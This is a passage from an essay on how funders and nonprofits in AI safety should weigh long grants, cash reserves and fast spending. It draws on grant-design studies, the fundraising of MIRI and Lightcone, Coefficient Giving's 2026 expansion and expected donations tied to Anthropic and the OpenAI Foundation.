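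The study also doesn't isolate the effect of a longer grant. Howard Hughes investigators had more money, freedom and prestige, and a gentler review. The difference in length was one of the smaller ones, since five years is only slightly longer than many NIH grants. The tolerance for failure may have mattered more, because a five-year grant with a strict review after one year would recreate the problem of the three-person group. Both sets of scientists also had longer funding than most AI safety groups get, so the study provides little evidence about extending grants from one year to three.

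### What scientists would do with a longer grant

In a newer study, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. They surveyed professors at 150 of the largest US research universities and offered each one a hypothetical grant, of randomly chosen size and length, that could pay for any research. They asked how the grant would change the professor's work, with options that included taking on riskier projects, working faster, moving into less familiar topics, expanding existing projects and making results more reliable.

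Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, but they made all professors less concerned with speed. Neither longer nor larger grants made professors more likely to work on accuracy. A grant 15 to 30 percent longer or larger changed the chance of choosing a given option by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Going from one year to three is a much bigger change and could have a bigger effect, but we can't assume the effect would grow in proportion.

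The result for tenure suggests that a long grant alone will not make AI safety researchers bolder. A tenured professor still has a job after a risky project fails, but a nonprofit researcher might not, even if the organization has three years of funding, because the director could blame the researcher for the failure. An organization that wants people to attempt difficult projects probably has to promise them some job security as well.

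In a second experiment, Myers and Tham asked how much money professors would give up for more time. Their answers fit a simple formula:

*value of a grant = amount^0.8 × length^0.2*

By this formula, someone with a typical US grant of $300,000 over three years would give up only about $21,000, or 7 percent, for a fourth year to spend the rest. Professors wanted money much more than time. Across the grants in the experiment, the average professor would give up about $50,000 for an extra year.

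This doesn't mean nonprofits should prefer large annual grants to long ones. In the experiment, an extra year came with no extra money, whereas a nonprofit asking for a three-year grant usually wants three years' worth of money. Professors also get a university salary for at least part of the year and can often find other grants. Those with easier access to other funding valued money most relative to time, as did those who minded risk less. A cautious researcher with one possible funder should therefore value time more than the average professor does, though we can't tell from the survey by how much.

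These effects may be smaller than those at Howard Hughes because professors are poor judges of how they would behave with seven or ten secure years. Few have ever had them, since grants of more than six years are exceptionally rare in the US. The Howard Hughes effects may also have come mostly from the other terms, or from differences between the scientists that the matching missed. Myers and Tham think the design of a grant matters more for who applies than for what recipients do afterwards. If they are right, an AI safety funder that offered long grants with patient reviews might mainly attract people who already had slow projects in mind. That could still be worth doing, because annual grants put those people off.

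### MIRI's six years without a fundraiser

A change of strategy is also a long project that produces few results at first. The organization has to stop work that its funders chose to support, often before it knows what will replace it. MIRI has made such a change while holding an unusually large reserve.

For most of its history, MIRI did technical research on how to build very capable AI without causing a catastrophe. It ran a fundraiser in 2019 and received major gifts in 2020 and 2021. MIRI (2024) says it began scaling back its research in late 2020 because it had come to think the work was going far too slowly, both there and elsewhere. It reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it turned to policy research and warning the public, to get governments to suspend developing the most advanced AI.

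MIRI planned to raise money again in 2024, but found that it still had about $16 million, enough for just over two years. This was partly luck, as most of its reserve was in stocks and bonds, which did well that year, and it had also spent less than expected. Because it was still above its two-year target, it called off the fundraiser.

By the end of 2025 the reserve was much smaller. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and have $10 million left. Its budget was growing, so it needed $16 million to cover two years and set out to raise the other $6 million. It received $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million. MIRI says these donations roughly tripled its reserves.

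| | Reserves ($ million) | Planned spending for the year ahead ($ million) | Months at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 16 | 6.5–7 | 27–30 |
| End of 2025, before the fundraiser | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Early 2026, after the gifts | About 26 | 8 | About 39 |

The reserve gave MIRI time to admit that its main program wasn't working. If it had relied on annual grants, it would have had to ask for money in 2021 or 2022, while it was winding down one strategy and had no clear replacement. A funder could reasonably have refused. Knowing this, MIRI might have continued the old research for longer, or announced a new plan before thinking it through. It could also have asked its old donors to pay for the rethink, and some of them might have agreed.

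The money also helped pay for work that took a long time to appear. MIRI's best-known product since the change is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that became a New York Times bestseller in 2025. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned back. A book can be awkward to show a funder halfway through the project, when the writing may be nearly done but nobody knows whether anyone will read it.

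This is a better argument for large reserves than the Nuclear Threat Initiative's general appeal to long-term goals, because it rests on something MIRI did with the time. It doesn't show that the new strategy is better than the old one, since a reserve can fund a bad change of direction as easily as a good one.

The reserve also let MIRI put off finding out what donors thought of its new work. At the end of 2024, more than a year after the change, it didn't know how many of its former supporters would fund that work. It invited donations partly to get an early sense of how easy it would be to grow, but it didn't run a full appeal for another year.

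That was probably a mistake, or at least a missed opportunity. If donors had rejected the new strategy in 2024, MIRI would have had more than two years to respond, rather than the 15 months it had by the time it held its fundraiser. Testing donors' support is least risky when an organization has plenty of money, because it can withstand a refusal. MIRI's rule of raising money when its reserves drop below two years delays that test until the money is running down.

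The delay was more defensible in 2021 and 2022, when MIRI had no finished plan for donors to judge. Once MIRI published its new strategy in 2024, anyone could object to it, not only donors, but an organization can ignore objections more easily than it can ignore running out of money.

The results of the test were hard to interpret. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million. Of these, 155 had given before and supplied 62 percent of the money, so at least some old supporters accepted the change. MIRI thought that low cryptocurrency prices might have reduced donations. The anonymous donor and Moskovitz gave 79 percent of the $16.3 million MIRI received in total, so their opinions decided whether it would have a modest reserve or a very large one.

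If MIRI spends $8 million a year and raises nothing more, its reserves will fall below its two-year target again in about 15 months. It could use that time for slow work and still run a small appeal each year to hear from its donors.

### Lightcone's yearly test

Lightcone Infrastructure has had to ask its donors for money much more often. Besides LessWrong, it runs Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley that it rents out for conferences and training programs. Interest on Lighthaven's mortgage is about $1 million a year. Lighthaven is a very long commitment, but Lightcone pays for part of it with money it raises a year at a time.

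Lightcone Infrastructure's campus cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including interest, and earned $3.2 million. Donors covered the difference and another $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects. They also had to cover a $1 million interest payment that Lightcone had put off after FTX's collapse disrupted the field's funding. Postponing the payment kept the organization going, but Lightcone then had to raise money for two payments in its next appeal, and it nearly had to borrow against a neighboring property to make them.

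Another rescue has had a similar cost, because Lightcone in effect spent some of its future grants. Jaan Tallinn helped it pay for a legal settlement with FTX's estate, on the understanding that half of his later support would be held back until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore matched donations to the 2025 appeal at 12.5 percent instead of 25.

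It began that appeal in December 2025 with less than a month of runway. It needed about $2 million to continue as before. With at least $1.4 million, it could get through the year by mortgaging the neighboring property, which would cost roughly $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income. If it raised less than $1.4 million, it expected to close and sell the campus.

MIRI raised 57 percent of its goal that same month and had to do more fundraising, but it could have kept going for about 20 months even without the later gifts. If Lightcone had raised the same share of the $2 million it needed, it would have had about $1.1 million and would have expected to shut down.

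Lightcone Infrastructure stayed open after its fundraiser. Its page on a donation platform, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), records $1,457,155, only about $57,000 above the closure threshold. The real total may be higher, since donors could also give in other ways. By November 2026 Lightcone was running the joint funding platform Lightcone Commons, which had decided its first round of grants.

The new platform continues work that Lightcone had cut back. Lightcone had helped build the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to allocate grants, which had distributed more than $100 million in five years. In 2025 it did less of this work, "largely owing to lack of funding", according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Besides the short runway, most of its funders had been less keen on this work than on its other projects, and Lightcone felt uncomfortable asking for money from grant programs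 it had helped to run. With more months of general funding, Lightcone could have avoided both problems by paying for the work without asking anyone to approve it.

Projects can be missing from an organization's plans for reasons other than money. In 2024 Lightcone had hoped to build a research institute modeled on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, if it had the time and money. When a reader asked why the next year's plans didn't mention the idea, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, answered that he was still thinking about it but had probably framed it wrongly. Someone counting projects lost to short runway could easily have included this one.

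Lightcone also did some slow work in 2025. It spent about eight months of staff time rewriting LessWrong's code, an improvement that few donors would notice. It also built websites for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and for MIRI's book. Another website, for a political report, took a week and several sleepless nights. Donors judge Lightcone as a whole, so it could point to the quick successes when it asked for money, an advantage the three-person group lacked.

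Lightcone's annual appeals have brought it outside scrutiny that MIRI went without. Its 2025 appeal ran to almost 15,000 words and quoted people who advised against donating. In the comments, someone who had given $100,000 the year before said they wouldn't repeat the gift because they valued LessWrong but were unenthusiastic about most of Lightcone's other projects. They also suggested that the team might do better to split up. The criticism was specific enough to be useful, and Lightcone's staff discussed it with the donor at length.

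But the same discussion shows how an annual appeal can favor quick results. Another donor had given reluctantly the previous year and felt better about giving this time, because there were "more concrete wins on display." That is a sensible way for a donor to judge an organization, but MIRI would have fared much worse by that standard in 2022.

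## How expected AI progress changes the value of reserves and long grants

MIRI took more than two years to rethink its strategy. That might seem far too long to a donor who expects transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, within five years. Such a donor may believe that money spent on safety now can achieve more than money spent in three years, when governments and companies may already have made the most important decisions. This is a reason against holding reserves, because money held in reserve isn't funding safety work. But it can also be a reason for longer grants, since an organization needs time to hire people and get them working, and a large commitment lets it start hiring at once.

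### What a year in the bank costs

Suppose an organization holds $1 million in reserve for a year, and over that year the value of money for safety work falls by 30 percent. When the organization finally spends the $1 million, it achieves only what $700,000 would achieve today, so holding the reserve has cost $300,000 in present value. In return, the reserve makes closure less likely. If closing would lose $3 million of value, because a skilled team would break up and abandon its projects, the reserve pays only if it lowers the chance of closure by more than 10 percentage points:

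*reduction needed in the chance of closure = reserve × yearly fall in value ÷ loss from closure*

The answer depends heavily on both numbers. For a reserve of $1 million, these are the reductions needed, in percentage points:

| Yearly fall in the value of money | Closure loses $1 million | Closure loses $3 million | Closure loses $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
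| 30% | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 50 | 17 | 5 |

Someone who expects transformative AI to take decades would use the figure in the top row or a lower one. Interest could then cover almost the whole cost. At 5 percent interest, the $1 million grows to $1.05 million, which is worth $997,500 after a 5 percent fall. With a 30 percent fall, interest reduces the cost only from $300,000 to $265,000.

If an organization has an 80 percent chance of renewal and a reserve would save it after half of all refusals, the reserve lowers its chance of closure by 10 percentage points. With $3 million at stake, the reserve breaks even if the money held in it loses 30 percent of its value. If the chance of renewal is 95 percent, the same reserve lowers the chance of closure by only 2.5 points, which is enough to justify a 5 percent loss of value but not a 15 percent loss. A well-funded group that expects rapid AI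 progress has a fairly weak case for a large reserve, while a group whose funding is doubtful may still need one.

Shorter timelines can also increase how much is lost when a nonprofit closes. If replacing a team takes two years and transformative AI is four years away, closure loses the team's work for half of the remaining time. Much less is lost if the staff would quickly find similar jobs at other safety groups.

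Money might not lose value at all for some groups. AI systems may let a research group get more work done with $1 million next year than it could today, which is a reason to delay spending. That reason doesn't apply to a group trying to influence a bill before this year's vote.

### Why urgency can favour a long grant

Suppose transformative AI is three years away and a new research group needs a year to recruit and become productive. A grant made today would fund 24 productive months before transformative AI arrives, while a grant made in two years would fund none.

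| When the money arrives | Productive months if transformative AI is 3 years away | Productive months if it is 10 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 | 108 |
| In one year | 12 | 96 |
| In two years | 0 | 84 |

A one-year delay removes half of the productive time in the first case and 11 percent in the second. An established team that can start immediately loses a third of its time in the first case, close to the 30 percent in the reserve example. The table oversimplifies by treating every month as equally useful and all later work as worthless, but it shows why a delay hurts new groups most.

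Annual grants suit such a group badly because it would have to apply for renewal before its staff had produced anything. A three-year grant would cover the whole period, even if the funder paid it in annual instalments, as long as the promise was firm enough for the group to rely on when hiring.

A grant is harder to justify if it runs well past the date when the funder expects transformative AI. A funder that expects it in three years might prefer to spend a five-year budget in three and pay for a larger team. Rapid change also makes plans go out of date, and a funder that has committed all its money can't respond to new developments. General support lets the grantee change its plans, but it doesn't free up money for the funder to back a different organization.

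### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving has already acted on this reasoning. These are its commitments in millions of dollars:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 30 |
| 2025 | 351 | 65 |
| 2026 | More than 1,000 expected | More than 150 by September |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover two or three years, so grantees' yearly spending will rise more slowly than total commitments.

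The head of Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave two main reasons for the expansion: transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and many new donors may start giving. Nobody knows how much these donors will give or when, but organizations need time to expand, hire and plan, so Coefficient thinks money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. Organizations that grow now should be able to use the later donations well.

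The two reasons carry different risks. Coefficient thinks most of the work will still have been worth doing if transformative AI takes longer than expected. But if the new donors don't appear, organizations that grew in anticipation of them will have payrolls that perhaps only Coefficient can cover.

Besides approving grants faster, Coefficient now encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger budgets, including more money for computing and higher salaries. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. This is its largest AI safety grant so far, although new groups usually start on small, short grants. Project Tailwind is a program to find founders for more organizations.

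Only one of Coefficient's AI teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across different arrival dates. Coefficient also expects to keep turning down many good proposals, because it prioritizes impact over giving money away quickly.

### Money that waits for a grantmaker

A funder's delays can cost as much as a grantee's reserve, without protecting any particular grantee as a reserve does. Coefficient has said that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year. A new grantmaker would direct $30 million or more, so if the value of money falls by 30 percent a year, that delay costs at least $9 million.

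A hurried grantmaker will make more mistakes, but in this example they would have to waste more than 30 percent of the money through haste before waiting a year became the better choice. If the yearly fall were 5 percent, wasting 5 percent would be enough. Neither figure accounts for grants that do active harm, and the risk of harm is a better reason for caution than the risk of waste.

Coefficient's staff have given several reasons why a group they rate highly can still be short of money. The group may be waiting for a renewal, or it may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when staff don't have time to investigate it again. Some groups are also looking for other funders so that they depend less on Coefficient. A group waiting for a renewal may have to spend its reserve on salaries while Coefficient still holds the money for its next grant.

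Other funders are short of staff too. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025 and entered 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear risk. Its public fund can respond to urgent opportunities within days, but it received only $1.5 million in 2025, from 2,171 donors.

The shortage also affects one of the richest new funders. OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises a job as the program's founding grantmaker, with a salary of $220,000 to $300,000. The role calls for at least three years of experience in AI safety, so the foundation is competing with Coefficient, Longview and research groups for a small number of people. Hiring a researcher as a grantmaker would leave one fewer person to do the research that grants fund.

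### Growth makes the old reserve too small

Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with its new grant. A group that triples its spending without adding to its savings has a third of its former runway, and its position is even worse if one funder pays for all the growth.

The organization in the earlier reserve example spent $200,000 a month, $120,000 of it from one funder, and needed $1.08 million to cover nine months without that funder. Suppose its spending grows to $600,000 a month and the same funder pays for all of the increase. The funder now supplies $520,000 a month, so the organization needs a reserve of $4.68 million to cover the same nine months. That is more than four times the old reserve, although spending has only tripled. The old $1.08 million would cover the loss for about two months.

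If money loses 30 percent of its value over a year, holding $4.68 million for that year would cost about $1.4 million in present value. It would be cheaper for the funder to promise six months' notice, because the organization would then need reserves for only three months of expenses, or $1.56 million. A funder that urges a grantee to grow quickly should probably promise this notice at the same time, because growth makes the grantee's old reserve inadequate.

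Hiring before expected donations arrive is even riskier. Suppose a group has $2.4 million in December and expects a large gift in April. If it hires immediately, raising its spending from $200,000 to $300,000 a month, its money will last until the end of July instead of the end of November. If the gift doesn't come until September, the group will already have run out of money, whereas it could still have paid its staff if it had waited to hire.

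### The money from AI companies

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of shares with its own shares.

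Little of this money is ready to spend. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in February 2026 the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. But those who sold may not donate the money, and employees who do donate may choose global health or animal welfare over AI safety.

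The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest US charity by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for 2025. Almost all of the $167 billion is OpenAI equity or rights to shares, and the foundation gave only about $41 million that year. Its giving has since grown quickly. In early December 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had committed $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had already paid several hundred million dollars. The commitments equal only about 0.6 percent of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025.

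Much of this money isn't for AI safety. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for health datasets, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. The most relevant program is AI resilience. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. An even split among these four areas would give model safety about $33 million. He said details would follow soon, but in late September his essay was still the program's latest item on the OpenAI Foundation's home page. The foundation expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and health in the years ahead, so its effect on AI safety groups could become much larger.

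How much these donors will give each year is uncertain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put the philanthropic assets connected with OpenAI and Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion and thought it plausible that about 10 percent would be spent each year. The political theorist Rob Reich replied that wealthy donors in earlier booms had given about 1 to 1.5 percent a year.

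| Share given each year | Annual giving from $400 billion |
|---|---|
| 1–1.5%, Reich's figure for earlier donors | $4–6 billion |
| 5%, the usual minimum for private foundations | $20 billion |
| 10%, Berger's plausible rate | $40 billion |

These totals cover all causes. Even the lowest is several times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year, but a director can't tell from any of them what her own organization will receive. Berger also stressed that the asset figure depends on the share prices of two volatile companies.

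Reich worried that much of the money would sit in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Berger was less concerned because he believed these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich pointed out that this average can include accounts that pay out nothing for decades.

### Spending fast and holding back

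People who want donors to give quickly often make the same point about growth as Coefficient. Kaufman wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) that he usually gave away half of his income but was considering drawing on savings to give more. He had learned from running a pathogen-detection project that programs take time to scale, and he expected that Anthropic's donors would leave many good projects limited by capacity rather than money. When he wrote, a prediction market put the median date for Anthropic's stock market debut at June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. The debut came seven months before that date, at five times that valuation. This strengthens his case, although the donations could still be slow.

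*we need unhobbled donors* makes a similar argument for small donors and adds that the new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, so small donors can start neglected projects that the largest funders won't support. Reich argued for haste for a different reason, which is that fewer causes may need philanthropy if AI brings material abundance within 10 or 20 years. He concluded that donors who expect this should give much more now.

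People in this debate who resist spending quickly mainly doubt that organizations can use so much money well; hardly any think donors should hold money back as a general rule. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." The historian Benjamin Soskis expected AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but thought few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe."

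The question is also different for donors and charities. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* wanted charities to spend money immediately if that would do more good than investing it for five years, and would be furious to find one investing donations and waiting. Donors can invest the money themselves. This is a good objection to a charity that saves in the hope of better opportunities later, but a much weaker one to a reserve kept as insurance, because a donor who promises to help in an emergency may respond slowly or have changed their mind.

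The best argument for insurance in AI safety is that several funders could run short of money together, as they did after FTX's collapse. How much the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff can give depends on AI companies' share prices. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so some of the money behind Coefficient may depend on those prices too. Share prices would be especially likely to fall if AI progress slowed. In that case, donations would shrink just when timelines had lengthened, and saved money would have kept more of its value.

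Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and closure would lose $3 million of value:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of money over the year | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Cost of holding $1 million | $500,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Reduction in the chance of closure | 5 points | 20 points | 12.5 points |
| Value of that reduction | $150,000 | $600,000 | $375,000 |

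The reserve is a bad idea if progress is fast, but it is worth holding on average because it is so useful if progress is slow. A director who is sure that transformative AI is close would ignore the slow case, but few people should be that sure. A reserve held in case progress is slow shouldn't be invested in AI companies' shares.

### Groups the growth may miss

Coefficient's grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total about $298 million, equal to nearly 30 percent of the $1 billion it expects to commit this year. Concentrating money saves grantmakers time, because investigating one grant of $50 million takes far less work than investigating 500 grants of $100,000. It also means that total funding can grow very fast while little of it reaches small organizations. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund removed one of their main sources of money, and its successor and Lightcone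 Commons may fill only part of the gap.

Controversial groups have had mixed results with funders. Lightcone lost institutional funders, and Forethought didn't fit Good Ventures' preferences, though Coefficient recommended it. But Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million while it was campaigning for governments to halt the most advanced AI development. These examples all predate most of Coefficient's 2026 expansion, so they don't show how such groups have done since. Coefficient's totals don't show this either, because it describes them as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding and doesn't mention policy.

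The new donors may widen the difference. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) predicted that Anthropic's stock market debut probably wouldn't help Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, but that research on the inner workings of AI models should receive an influx of money. Anthropic's employees are unlikely to fund a campaign to halt their employer's main business, though some may. The company's matching program reportedly covers gifts to ordinary charities but not to the type of nonprofit that can lobby without limit, so it costs an employee more to get a dollar to one of those nonprofits. In 2025, Longview described US policy advocacy as underfunded.

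How quickly money loses value affects how much a group should save. Suppose that money for a popular research topic loses 30 percent of its value in a year because transformative AI gets closer (15 percent) and new donors take up the best opportunities (18 percent of what remains). A campaign group that those donors avoid faces only the first loss. With $3 million at stake, its $1 million reserve is worth holding if it lowers the chance of closure by at least 5 percentage points, rather than the 10 needed with both losses. The group would probably also take longer to replace a lost funder, which makes the reserve more useful.

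Even if their directors agree about when transformative AI will arrive, it could therefore be sensible for the research group to spend its savings and the campaign group to add to its own. The campaign group will find it harder to raise money for its reserve, so a small donor who wants to support it could do a lot of good by contributing to that reserve.
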